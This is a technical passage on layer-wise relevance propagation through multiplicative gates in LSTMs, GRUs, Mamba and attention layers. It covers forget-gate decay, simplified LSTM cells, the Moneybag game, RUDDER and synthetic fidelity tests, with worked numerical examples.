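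Ding and colleagues drew their evidence from individual translations. In one, the network produced "in the history of the history of the history of the americans". For the second "history", the most relevant words were the Chinese words for "American" and "history" and the English "the" just before it. Ding and colleagues concluded that the English context and faulty attention had both contributed to the repetition. They also found that most context words often had high relevance for the hidden states used to generate the English words. These high scores may reflect how the network works, but the proportional rule can also produce large scores by itself.

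Dividing relevance between a gate and a signal in proportion to their values produces very large scores when the two nearly cancel in the sum. If the gate is 0.9 and the signal is −0.8, their sum is only 0.1, so the rule multiplies the relevance by 9 for the gate and −8 for the signal. With a signal of −0.89, these factors would be 90 and −89. With a signal of −0.91, they would be −90 and 91. Both factors would change sign even though the product of gate and signal would change only from −0.801 to −0.819. Gates are always positive and tanh signals are often negative, so an LSTM can produce such near-cancellations in many places.

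A stabiliser limits the scores but breaks conservation. Arras and colleagues used 0.001 for the other rules, but the proportional rule was numerically unstable at that value. They tried seven values between 0.001 and 1 and took the smallest that worked, 0.2. In the example, this value reduces the scores to 3 and −2.67, which add up to 0.33, so the stabiliser absorbs two thirds of the relevance.

The absolute-value rule avoids the cancellation because its shares always lie between 0 and 1. But it still adds a gate to a signal, a sum the network never computes. A gate of 0.45 and a signal of −1.6 also multiply to −0.72, so the rest of the network receives the same number. Yet the gate's share changes from 0.53 to 0.22 under the absolute-value rule and from 9 to −0.39 under the proportional rule. Equal halves and signal-take-all give the same scores in both cases.

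Any relevance that a gate receives also has to pass through the gate's sigmoid, where the epsilon-rule is unstable if the weighted sum is near zero. The gate is then about half open, which is an ordinary state for an LSTM. For example, if the contributions to the sum are 0.51 and −0.50, splitting a relevance of 1 into equal halves gives the gate 0.5, which the epsilon-rule without a stabiliser turns into messages of 25.5 and −25.

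The equal-halves rule also reduces the relevance of the content that the gates let through. Within one time step, new content passes through the input gate and then the output gate. Each gate takes half of the relevance propagated back through it, so the cell input gets a quarter of what it would get under signal-take-all.

### The case for giving everything to the signal

Arras and colleagues argued in 2017 that signal-take-all accounts for the gate indirectly, though it seems to ignore it. The gate affects the size of the product in the forward pass, and the epsilon-rule uses that size to divide relevance at the next weighted sum above.

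In the LSTM cell from the first section, the state of 2.45 is the sum of 2 from the old content and 0.45 from the new content, whose value of 0.5 is multiplied by an input gate of 0.9. If the state's relevance is also 2.45, the epsilon-rule assigns 2 to the old content's product and 0.45 to the new content's product. Signal-take-all then passes these amounts to the contents and none to the gates. If the input gate were 0.1, the new content would receive only 0.05, so the gate's value still determines how much relevance the content receives.

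In their 2019 chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues added that this matches the original purpose of gates, which was to control the flow of information rather than be information themselves.

Signal-take-all is also easy to program. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that it equals gradient × input if the software treats the gate as a constant during the backward pass. Let $\delta$ be the gradient at the product $gs$, so that the product's relevance is $R_p = \delta g s$. The signal's gradient is $\delta g$, and multiplying it by the signal gives $\delta g s$, the whole relevance. The gate's gradient is zero, so the gate receives no relevance. In an LSTM, the program must also replace the slope of each tanh with the ratio of its output to its input, as the epsilon-rule requires.

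The second argument uses deep Taylor decomposition. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the weighted sums that enter the gate and the signal. Arras and colleagues assumed that the relevance of the product is proportional to the product itself:

$$\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\cdot\tanh(z_s)\cdot c_p$$

Here $c_p$ is a constant chosen so that the formula gives the actual relevance at the actual inputs. At a root point, this formula gives zero. The sigmoid is never zero, so the signal must be, which means that $\tilde z_s = 0$. The nearest root leaves the gate as it is, at $(z_g, 0)$. The first-order terms of the expansion are

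$$R_g = \sigma'(\tilde z_g)\tanh(\tilde z_s)\,c_p\,(z_g-\tilde z_g) = 0$$

$$R_s = \sigma(\tilde z_g)\tanh'(\tilde z_s)\,c_p\,(z_s-\tilde z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,c_p\,z_s$$

The gate's term is zero at every root because $\tanh(0)=0$. For a weighted sum, by contrast, choosing a suitable root can justify almost any division of relevance.

This conclusion depends on expanding in terms of the weighted sums. In terms of the gate's value and the signal's value, the formula is $g\,s\,c_p$, so a closed gate ($g=0$) is also a root. Expanding there gives all the relevance to the gate. With a gate of 0.2 and a signal of −0.8, this root is nearer than the one at $s=0$. The deep Taylor argument therefore works because a sigmoid can approach zero but never reach it, while tanh passes through zero.

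Arras and colleagues also point out that a product of two sigmoids has no root, and they suggest that it needs a different rule.

### Where the expansion is exact

The signal's term differs from the relevance that signal-take-all assigns. In the numerical example, a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8 come from weighted sums of about 2.20 and −1.10. For a relevance of 1, the constant $c_p$ is 1/(−0.72), or about −1.39. The signal's term is then 0.9 · (−1.39) · (−1.10) = 1.37, which is 37% more than the available relevance. The higher-order terms account for the difference of −0.37.

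The mismatch occurs because tanh flattens as its input grows, while the expansion uses its slope at zero. At a weighted sum of 3, the signal's term is about three times the actual relevance. Choosing another root changes this term. A root with the gate at 0.5, for example, gives the signal 0.76.

If the network uses the identity function in place of tanh, the formula becomes $\sigma(z_g)\cdot z_s\cdot c_p$. With the gate fixed, this is a straight line through zero in $z_s$, so the first-order term equals the whole relevance. A ReLU works equally well, because it is the identity when active, and when inactive it makes the product zero, so there is no relevance to divide.

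Of the three products in a standard LSTM, the forget gate's product already meets this condition. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state directly, without a tanh, so the expansion is exact. The input and output gates each multiply the result of a tanh. For these two gates, deep Taylor decomposition supports sending the relevance to the signal, but the amount of relevance sent depends on a separate LRP convention, which passes relevance through an activation function unchanged.

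### When the gate carries information

Gates are themselves functions of the input, and a network can learn to store or use information through them. Take a small model with two inputs, in which the first opens or closes a gate for the second:

$$f(x) = \sigma(10x_1 - 5)\cdot x_2$$

With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the gate is 0.993 and the prediction score is 1.99. Signal-take-all assigns the whole score to $x_2$ and none to $x_1$. But if $x_1$ were 0, the gate would be 0.007 and the score would fall to 0.01. The heatmap therefore makes $x_1$ look irrelevant, even though it determined whether the score was near 2 or near 0.

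The equal-halves rule detects $x_1$, but its scores are hard to interpret. The gate gets a relevance of 0.99. Its weighted sum is 5, with 10 coming from $x_1$ and −5 from the bias, so the epsilon-rule without a stabiliser assigns twice the gate's relevance, 1.99, to $x_1$ and −0.99 to the bias. Since $x_2$ gets 0.99, $x_1$ appears twice as relevant as $x_2$, and their scores add up to 2.98, which is 1.5 times the prediction score.

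In a standard LSTM, the rule often leaves out less than in this model, because each word feeds the cell input as well as the gates. A word that acts partly through a gate can still receive relevance through the cell input. The rule leaves out only the word's effect through the gates, but that may be most of the effect of a word such as "not".

Arras and colleagues found signs of the problem in their experiments. On simple arithmetic tasks, signal-take-all performed worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, which suggested to them that the gates had begun to store the values of the numbers. They note that the same can happen when a network adds only positive numbers. In a reinforcement-learning task, signal-take-all gave no relevance to an event that affected the outcome through an input gate. They proposed either changing the LSTM so that its gates cannot carry such information or using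 a different rule for the products.

A third option is to leave the gates out of the calculation. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which explains predictions of how much longer equipment will last, treats a detailed backward pass through the LSTM as beyond its scope. It divides the LSTM's relevance among the input features according to the absolute sizes of their weights. This avoids having to decide how relevance passes through a multiplication, but the shares don't depend on the input values, so a sensor with large weights gets the same share whether it reads zero or an extreme value.

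### GRUs and temporal graph networks

The GRU computes its new state as $u_t\odot h_{t-1} + (1-u_t)\odot\tilde h_t$, a blend of its old state and a candidate. The gate in the second product is one minus a sigmoid, which also lies between 0 and 1, and the 2017 film-review study already allowed for such gates. Signal-take-all therefore assigns the first product's relevance to the old state and the second's to the candidate. The candidate contains a third product, the reset gate times the old state, and the old state receives that product's relevance too.

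The objection about information is stronger for the update gate, because this gate selects between two contents. Suppose the old state is 1 and the candidate is −1. With an update gate of 0.9 the new state is 0.8, and with a gate of 0.1 it is −0.8. The gate alone determines the sign of the result, but signal-take-all gives it no relevance in either case. This is easy to miss when the root-point argument is applied to each product separately. The blend as a whole has a root at an update gate of 0.5, which can be reached by changing only the gate.

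Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks*, apply signal-take-all to GRUs in temporal graph networks, which make predictions from events between pairs of nodes, such as emails between two people. Each node has a memory vector, which a GRU or similar unit updates when the node takes part in an event. Earlier explanation methods treated the final memory as fixed, so they could not trace a prediction back to the events that had shaped that memory. Liu and colleagues send relevance back through the updates, one event at a time. They justify signal-take-all with the familiar argument that a gate controls the flow of information but is not information itself.

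Their worked example follows the second component of a two-component memory through one update. The component was 0.3 before the event, the candidate is 0.080 and the gate gives the candidate a weight of 0.549, so the new value is 0.451 · 0.3 + 0.549 · 0.080 = 0.179. About 75% of its relevance goes directly to the old memory and 25% to the candidate. The candidate also depends partly on the old memory, which brings the old memory's total to about 85%. The other node's memory gets 6%, and the time since the event gets 9%. The gate affects all these shares, but the inputs receive no relevance for their effect on the gate.

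Relevance is not always conserved exactly, because the shares need not add up to 1 when a full recurrent weight matrix mixes the components of the old memory. In the GRU that Liu and colleagues describe, the reset gate acts after this mixing, but their propagation formula applies the gate before it, as in the original GRU of Cho and colleagues. The two versions agree in the worked example because its weight matrix does not mix the components.

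On nine data sets, the events selected by the method reproduced the network's predictions better than those selected by four other methods. This comparison supports tracing the memory back through time but does not isolate the effect of the product rule.

### Mamba

Mamba-type state-space models contain several kinds of product. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found three places where gradient × input fails to conserve relevance in these models, and changed the backward pass at each.

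The simplest case is the activation function SiLU, $y = x\cdot\sigma(x)$, in which an input acts as its own gate. For $x=1$ the output is 0.73, but gradient × input gives 0.93 because it also includes the effect of $x$ on the sigmoid. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid as a constant, which gives 0.73. Both factors come from the same input, so this doesn't take relevance away from another input.

The second change concerns the state-space update, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, and the factor $C_t$ that turns the state into an output. $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on the input, and gradient × input counts that dependence as well as the products. MambaLRP treats all three as constants. The update is then an ordinary weighted sum, and the epsilon-rule without a stabiliser divides its relevance between the old state and the new input. This is in effect signal-take-all, and the objection about information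 applies with some force, because Mamba uses these factors to select what to keep and what to discard. A word that erases earlier content by making $A_t$ small gets no relevance for doing so.

At the third place, the output of the state-space part meets another gate:

$$y = z_A\cdot z_B$$

Here $z_A$ is the output of the state-space part and $z_B$ is the SiLU of a weighted sum of the same input. Gradient × input again counts the product twice. MambaLRP gives each factor half of the relevance. In software, this means treating half of the product as a constant:

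$$y = 0.5\,(z_A\cdot z_B) + 0.5\,[z_A\cdot z_B]_{\text{constant}}$$

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also considered treating $z_B$ as a constant, which would be signal-take-all. They preferred splitting the relevance equally because it stays closer to the direction of the gradient. To test both rules, they removed parts of the input in order of relevance, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured how the prediction score changed. They compared the rules by the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, where higher is better.

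| Backward pass | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes, with equal halves at the output gate | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the change to SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the change at the output gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Signal-take-all at the output gate | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the change to the state-space update | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Treating the state-space factors as constants had by far the largest effect. At the output gate, however, signal-take-all did worse than leaving the doubled relevance uncorrected, probably because this gate carries information about the input that the heatmap should reflect. Unlike an LSTM gate, whose values lie between 0 and 1, this gate uses SiLU, which can produce large positive values and small negative ones, so $z_B$ can amplify the other factor or reverse its sign. This makes the distinction between gate and signal much weaker, and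 treating the two factors equally is easier to defend.

With all three changes, the relevance scores added up to nearly the prediction score, and biases accounted for the remaining difference. The sum of the gradient × input scores was often far from the prediction score. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect the same rules to work for other recent recurrent models with multiplicative gates.

### Products in attention layers

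Many current language models combine recurrent layers with attention, where relevance must also pass through a multiplication. An attention layer multiplies each word's value vector by an attention weight that sets how much the word counts, and both depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes two ways to propagate relevance through this product. One divides the relevance equally between the attention weight and the value, and the other sends none through the attention weight. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* applies signal-take-all, treating the attention weight as the gate.

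Researchers also combine the rules in opposite ways. *RelP* (2025), a method for finding which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, treats attention weights as constants and uses equal halves at multiplicative gates to keep relevance from doubling. For the attention-based version of their temporal graph network, Liu and colleagues use equal halves for the attention products and signal-take-all for the GRU gates. Two LRP heatmaps of the same hybrid model can therefore differ solely because they were made with different product rules.

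## Memory and the passage of relevance back through time

At every step, an LSTM adds new content to what remains of its old cell state. Relevance that reaches the final cell state therefore passes back through many sums and forget gates before it reaches the first words of a sentence. With the epsilon-rule at the sums and signal-take-all at the gates, a short calculation gives the relevance each earlier step receives.

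### The product of forget gates

Take one component of the cell state, and let $p_t = i_t z_t$ be the content that the cell writes at step $t$, after the input gate. The update is then

$$c_t = p_t + f_t\,c_{t-1}$$

Write the relevance of the final cell state as $c_T\,\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the relevance per unit of content. Without a stabiliser, the epsilon-rule gives $p_T\,\kappa$ to the new content and $f_T\,c_{T-1}\,\kappa$ to the product of the forget gate and the old state. Signal-take-all passes the whole of that product's relevance to the old state, which therefore receives its own value times $f_T\,\kappa$. This has the same form as the starting point, with a new constant. Arras and colleagues repeat the calculation one step at a time and obtain

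$$R_{p_t} = p_t\left(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\right)\kappa$$

The relevance of an earlier step is the value it stored, multiplied by every later forget gate and by a constant that is the same for all steps. Suppose a cell writes 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5 in three steps, and its forget gate is 0.9 at the second step and 0.5 at the third. If $\kappa$ is 1, the relevances are:

| Step | Content written | Product of later forget gates | Relevance |
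|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sum | | | 0.76 |

The product of the forget gates shrinks exponentially unless the gates stay very close to 1. A forget gate that stays at 0.9 leaves about 0.5% of a stored value after 50 steps, while one that stays at 0.99 leaves about 60%. After 500 steps, even a gate at 0.99 leaves less than 1%. Each component of the cell state has its own forget gate, so a word's contribution can fade from one component within a few steps and remain in another until the end of the text.

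The derivation simplifies the LSTM by assuming that the cell input $z_t$ depends only on the current input. In a standard LSTM, $z_t$ also depends on the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, and the formula omits the relevance that flows from $p_t$ through $h_{t-1}$ to the earlier cell states.

The omission can greatly change the attribution. For example, suppose a cell holds the value 1 and has a forget gate of 0.5, but restores the lost half at every step from its own previous output. All later inputs and all biases are zero. After ten steps, the formula attributes 0.1% of the final state to the first step and the rest to the later steps. The full backward pass attributes all of it to the first step, because the later steps only restored what the first step had stored.

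### A fading heatmap and a fading memory

If early words get almost no relevance, either the network has forgotten them or the method has lost track of them. Along the direct route through the cell state, the network has forgotten. Substituting each cell state into the next gives

$$c_T = \sum_t p_t \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s$$

Apart from $\kappa$, the relevances are the terms of this sum. If only 0.5% of the first step's content is left in the cell, a heatmap that gave the first step a larger share would misrepresent the memory. Gradient × input with the gates held constant gives the same shares, so the forget gate reduces the shares of early inputs just as much under LRP.

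A heatmap can also fade over early words when the network has kept all the information from them. An early word may affect the output by setting a gate many steps later, and signal-take-all assigns no relevance to gates.

The forget gate values show how much content survived along the direct path through the cell state, and changing an early input shows whether the output still depends on it through any path. The clearest evidence of memory comes from tasks that can be solved only by using an early input, because a network that reliably solves them must have retained information from that input.

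Arras and colleagues regard the formula as support for LRP, because relevance follows what the cell stored and kept. They also call the decay a problem, which they address by changing the network.

### LSTM cells redesigned for explanation

In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues proposed three simplified LSTM cells. The most elaborate has a memory that can never decrease:

$$z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z)$$

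$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t)$$

The constants $a_g$ and $a_h$ are scaling factors between 1 and 4, and the cell state starts at zero. The forget gate is omitted because its value is always 1, so stored content does not decay over time. The sigmoid makes every cell input positive, so contributions to the cell state cannot cancel each other, and the epsilon-rule never divides by a small difference between large numbers there. The external input enters the cell only through $z_t$, and the gates receive only the outputs of memory cells.

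A memory cell that only grows tends to drift upwards even without input. With zero input, zero hidden state, no biases and $a_g = 4$, the cell would add 4 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 1 at every step and saturate the tanh almost at once. Arras and colleagues therefore give the cell input and the input gate negative biases. With both biases at −3, the cell adds about 0.009 per step, or 0.9 over 100 steps.

These biases can reverse the sign of a word's relevance in the backward pass. Suppose a word contributes 2 to the weighted sum of a cell input whose bias is −3. The word raises the sigmoid from 0.05 to 0.27, but the sum is still −1, so the epsilon-rule gives the word −2 times the relevance of the cell input, a negative score for content that it helped to store. Leaving the bias out of the denominator would avoid this.

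The Markov cell also drops the output gate, so that $h_t = a_h\tanh(c_t)$. It is named after the Markov property, which holds when the future depends on the past only through the present state. A forget gate can later erase an input's contribution, and an output gate can hide it for many steps before revealing it. With neither gate, later inputs cannot alter or hide what the cell has stored.

The gateless cell removes the input gate as well:

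$$c_t = c_{t-1} + z_t$$

This leaves no product through which relevance has to pass, and the choice of product rule disappears.

| Change | What it secures | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate fixed at 1 | Stored content keeps its share over time | The cell cannot discard outdated content |
| Positive cell input | Contributions to the cell state cannot cancel | Opposing evidence needs separate cells, and the state can drift |
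| Cell input cut off from the hidden state | Its relevance goes only to the current input and the bias | Context can affect what a word writes only through the input gate |
| Gates cut off from the external input | An input enters the cell by one route | A gate cannot react to a word until the next step |
| No output gate | Later inputs cannot hide stored content | The cell cannot hold content back until it is needed |
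| No gates at all | No product rule is necessary | Context cannot affect what a word writes |

According to Arras and colleagues, even the gateless cell can solve sequential problems, because different cells can learn different biases and specialise in different time steps. But its final state is a plain sum over the steps, so shuffling the inputs doesn't change it unless the inputs encode their positions. Without that information, for example, "not good but cheap" and "good but not cheap" would produce the same final state. Arras and colleagues expect that a simplified LSTM could solve the same problems as a standard one, perhaps with more memory cells, but they left controlled tests of this to future work.

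### The Moneybag and the coins

Arras and colleagues used the Markov cell, which keeps its input gate, to test whether relevance should flow through that gate. In their game, an agent moves left or right along a line with a Moneybag and several coins. Only coins collected after the Moneybag earn a reward, and the agent receives the whole reward at the end.

They trained the LSTM to predict this final reward from a record of the game. Four binary features describe each step: whether the agent has the Moneybag, whether it has collected a coin, and which of the two moves it made. They then propagated relevance back from the prediction using different product rules.

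With signal-take-all, the coins received relevance and the Moneybag received none. The network had stored the Moneybag in memory and used that memory to open the input gate of a coin counter. The counter's gates read only other cells' outputs, and its cell input reads only the current step, so the Moneybag could affect the counter only through the gate. Signal-take-all passes no relevance through the gate, but the proportional and equal-halves rules do, and they assigned relevance to both the Moneybag and the moves that led to it. In a game without the Moneybag, the coins correctly received no relevance.

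Suppose the agent collects the Moneybag and then three coins worth 1 each. Without the Moneybag, the reward would fall from 3 to 0, and without one coin it would fall to 2. Occlusion would therefore score the Moneybag 3 and each coin 1, for a total of 6. Signal-take-all gives each coin 1 and the Moneybag 0. If biases absorb nothing, the equal-halves rule gives each coin 0.5 and the Moneybag 1.5. These are also the Shapley values of this game.

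In the experiment, a small amount of relevance remained trapped in the LSTM, mainly at the input gate of the first step, so the rules that pass relevance to the gate did not fully conserve it. The published evidence consists of heatmaps for individual games, which show that signal-take-all can fail but not how often it does. They also do not show that gates should receive relevance in a standard LSTM, where an early event can also reach a counter through the recurrent connections to the cell input.

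### RUDDER and delayed rewards

The Moneybag game is a small example of a general problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. If the reward comes long after the decisive action, the agent has difficulty telling which action earned it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed solving this with contribution scores. An LSTM learns to predict the return, the total reward of an episode, and each action then receives an immediate reward equal to its contribution to the prediction.

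They illustrate the problem with a business that repairs and sells watches. To decide whether a brand is worth repairing, the owner needs to know the delivery costs that will follow, but weather and other unrelated delays also affect those costs. A model trained on completed deliveries can learn to recognise the unrelated causes and attribute to each the costs it adds. The owner can then include the remaining costs in the decision to repair.

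Earlier systems used the gradient of a predicted return to improve an agent's actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that such a sensitivity analysis does not measure how much an action contributed to the return, and that the gradients can vanish or explode.

They considered LRP and integrated gradients for computing the contributions but preferred a simpler method. The LSTM predicts the final return at every step, and the new reward is the change in that prediction:

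$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}, \qquad \hat G_{-1} = 0$$

Suppose the predictions in a coin game are 1 at the start, 2.5 after the agent picks up the Moneybag, 2 after a move away from the coins, and 3 at the end. The new rewards are 1, 1.5, −0.5 and 1, which add up to the final prediction of 3. The agent receives the reward for the Moneybag as soon as it finds it, and no rule is needed for passing relevance through a gate. LRP and integrated gradients, by contrast, can use later events to score an earlier action, so the new reward may depend on more than the present situation. Arjona-Medina and colleagues expected such a reward to have a high variance.

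The differences add up to a fixed total, as relevance does in LRP. RUDDER adds a final correction for any prediction error, so every episode keeps its original return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that this leaves the best strategies unchanged, even if the redistribution is poor. With an ideal redistribution, the expected future reward is always zero, and the agent can judge an action by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it.

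If the last state records everything the agent has achieved, an LSTM could predict the return from that state alone, and the earlier actions would get no credit. To prevent this, RUDDER feeds the LSTM the differences between successive states, so that no single input summarises the whole episode. For its artificial tasks, it also uses an LSTM without forget and output gates.

On three such tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method it was compared with, at every delay tested. In one, the agent had to accept small immediate penalties to reach a bomb, for a 50% chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end. RUDDER's advantage over several methods appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

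The results on 52 Atari video games were more modest. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, and compared the combination with the algorithm alone. With RUDDER, the algorithm learned faster on average in 32 games and slower in 20, and its final scores were higher in 29 and lower in 23. If RUDDER made no difference to final scores, it would still come out ahead in at least 29 games about a quarter of the time by chance. The gains were clearest in four games selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER moved reward to the actions that steered the ball. Training the LSTM takes extra time, it has difficulty with very long sequences, and its prediction errors can create spurious rewards.

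Later work has questioned how well the LSTM can learn its task. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the underlying hypothesis that fitting the return gives the LSTM a hidden state that helps assign the return to the most relevant steps. Accurate prediction does not guarantee this. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes long-term return prediction as a hard optimisation problem that also requires data from the agent's current behaviour. Its alternative method learns a reward for each step from random samples of 64 steps out of 1,000 and generally outperformed RUDDER and the other baselines.

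*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) revisits the watch-repair task, with 50 steps between the decision and the return. The method it compares with RUDDER uses a statistical test to find which components of the state the agent's actions control, and credits only the decisions that changed them. Over 20 runs, this method learned the task in an average of 1,532 episodes, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The test identified the correct components in every run. The task suits such a test because the agent can observe the whole state, which has few components. RUDDER does not need a list of components to test.

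### Relevance of paths across time steps

A heatmap gives each input one number and hides the route by which relevance arrived. Work from 2026 keeps track of the routes. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, the basic unit is a walk, which picks one neuron from every layer of the unrolled network. Let $n^{(l)}$ be the neuron that a walk visits in layer $l$, with the inputs in layer 0 and the output in layer $L$. The relevance of the walk is the product of the shares along it:

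$$R(n^{(0)},\dots,n^{(L)}) = R(n^{(L)})\prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n^{(l-1)}\mid n^{(l)})$$

Here neuron $n^{(l)}$ passes a fraction $R(n^{(l-1)}\mid n^{(l)})$ of its relevance to neuron $n^{(l-1)}$. The fractions from each neuron add up to 1, and so do the relevances of all walks. The arithmetic is the same as for the probabilities of a Markov chain, except that relevance can be negative.

Consider a network with two hidden units, in which unit A passes 70% of its relevance to A at the previous step and 30% to B, while unit B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. If all the relevance starts on A, four walks lead two steps back:

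| Walk back in time | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A to A to A | 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49 |
| A to B to A | 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.12 |
| A to A to B | 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 |
| A to B to B | 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18 |

Ordinary LRP gives only the final relevance of A (0.61) and B (0.39). The walks also show that 0.12 of A's relevance passed through B. The joint relevance of several neurons in different layers is the total relevance of all walks that pass through every one of them. Listing the walks is impossible for a long sequence, since 16 hidden units over 100 steps allow $16^{100}$ of them. An LRP backward pass can compute the total without listing them if it sets the relevance of all other neurons in the chosen layers to zero.

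The recurrent experiment used sequences of 100 steps in which every input was the same except the one at step 80. That input took one of two values and alone determined the correct class. A linear recurrent network with 16 hidden units classified every sequence correctly, so it must have retained information from step 80. Normalised relevance was highest at that step. Without normalisation, relevance exploded at the earliest steps and obscured the relevance of step 80.

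The unnormalised version used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0$, which breaks the usual requirement that $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Each recurrent step therefore multiplies the total relevance by 1.5. Going backwards through the sequence, the factor is about 3,300 by step 80 and about $4 \times 10^{17}$ by the first step. The experiment shows how severely a small violation of conservation distorts relevance over a long sequence, but it does not show that normalisation improves on standard LRP rules that already conserve relevance. The network also had no gates, so the experiment did not test the product rules or the forget gate.

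Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) extended the method to LSTMs by treating each time step as a module with its own shares. Their walks can stay in the cell state or pass through the hidden state, so they include the recurrent route that the forget-gate formula omits. However, the extension uses signal-take-all for the products, which gives every walk through a gate zero relevance, so tracing paths alone would not recover the Moneybag's relevance.

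Xiong and colleagues' experiments used GRUs rather than LSTMs in temporal graph networks. One experiment simulated an infection spreading among 500 people through pairwise contacts, and the network predicted who would be infected. The simulation revealed the likely chains of infection, so they could check whether the highest-scoring contacts linked an initial case to the person in question. Their method scored 0.844 on this measure, compared with 0.352 for occlusion and 0.125 for gradient × input.

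Much of the gain came from counting relevance that passes through a contact as well as relevance that ends there. A contact's own features record when it happened and whether both people wore masks, but the contact also transmits one person's history to the other. Counting only the relevance that ends at those features lowered the score to 0.563.

Joint relevance helped in a case where single scores failed. One person was infected through a chain of three contacts, one of which had a negative individual score. The true chain still had the highest joint relevance of any set of three contacts, at 1.13, compared with 0.73 for the next highest. A value above 1 is possible because other walks have negative relevance.

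The method is slower than gradient × input, taking about 20 minutes rather than five to explain one prediction on a record of 468,558 political events. Occlusion would have needed a separate forward pass for each event, which Xiong and colleagues estimated would take 325 days.

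## Fidelity, tested where the right explanation is known

Xiong and colleagues could check their infection scores because the simulation had recorded who infected whom. Real data rarely include such a record. For example, there is no record of how much each word of a film review contributed to a network's output. A direct test of fidelity, the agreement between the scores and a known correct explanation, therefore needs a task for which researchers can work out that explanation in advance.

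### Errors of the network and errors of the explanation

Arras and colleagues point out that a heatmap can look wrong for two reasons. If the word "not" gets no relevance, the method may have missed a word that the network used, or the network may not have used the word, in which case the heatmap is accurate.

A synthetic task removes much of this ambiguity. The researcher chooses the rule that connects inputs to outputs, trains a network until it makes almost no errors, and then computes the scores. If the scores are badly wrong, the network's small remaining errors are unlikely to be the reason.

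This reasoning has a gap, because a network can give the right output without using every relevant input. If two inputs always carry the same information, the network may rely on only one of them, and a heatmap that highlights only that one is correct. The cleanest tests therefore use tasks that a network can solve only by using every input that is supposed to matter.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

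In 2019, Arras and colleagues adapted the adding problem, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had used in 1996 to test long-range memory. Each step of the sequence is a vector with two components, one of which is a random number and the other zero. At two randomly chosen steps the number is in the first component, and the network has to add these two numbers or subtract the later one from the earlier one. At every other step the number is in the second component, and the network has to ignore it. A short subtraction sequence might look like this:

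| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second component | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected relevance | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The correct output is 0.4. The original adding problem used a separate marker to show which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues removed the marker because nobody knows how much relevance it should receive.

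Arras and colleagues used the smallest possible LSTM, with one memory cell, a linear output layer without a bias, and 17 weights in total. The numbers for addition lay between 0.5 and 1 or between −1 and −0.5, and those for subtraction between 0.5 and 1. The 10,000 training sequences had 4 to 10 steps, and the 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14. For each task, they trained 50 LSTMs, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001. This corresponds to a typical error of less than 0.01, which a network can only achieve if it uses both numbers and ignores the rest.

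For each method, the table gives the correlation between each number's relevance and its value, and the share of the total relevance, ignoring signs, that fell on the two steps that mattered. All figures are percentages, averaged over the 50 networks. A perfect method would score 100 on all three measures for addition, and 100, −100 and 100 for subtraction.

| Method | Addition: earlier number | Addition: later number | Addition: share on both | Subtraction: earlier number | Subtraction: later number | Subtraction: share on both |
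|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 99.960 | 99.954 | 99.68 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.990 | 99.990 | 99.82 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | 99.92 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 99.995 | 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.785 | 10.111 | 18.14 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP, absolute-value | 7.002 | 12.410 | 18.01 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
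| LRP, equal halves | 29.035 | 51.460 | 54.09 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |

Four methods had correlations above 99.9% on addition. On subtraction, only gradient × input and signal-take-all LRP tracked both numbers. The proportional and absolute-value rules assigned about 15% of the relevance to the two steps that mattered, as an even spread over 13 or 14 steps would.

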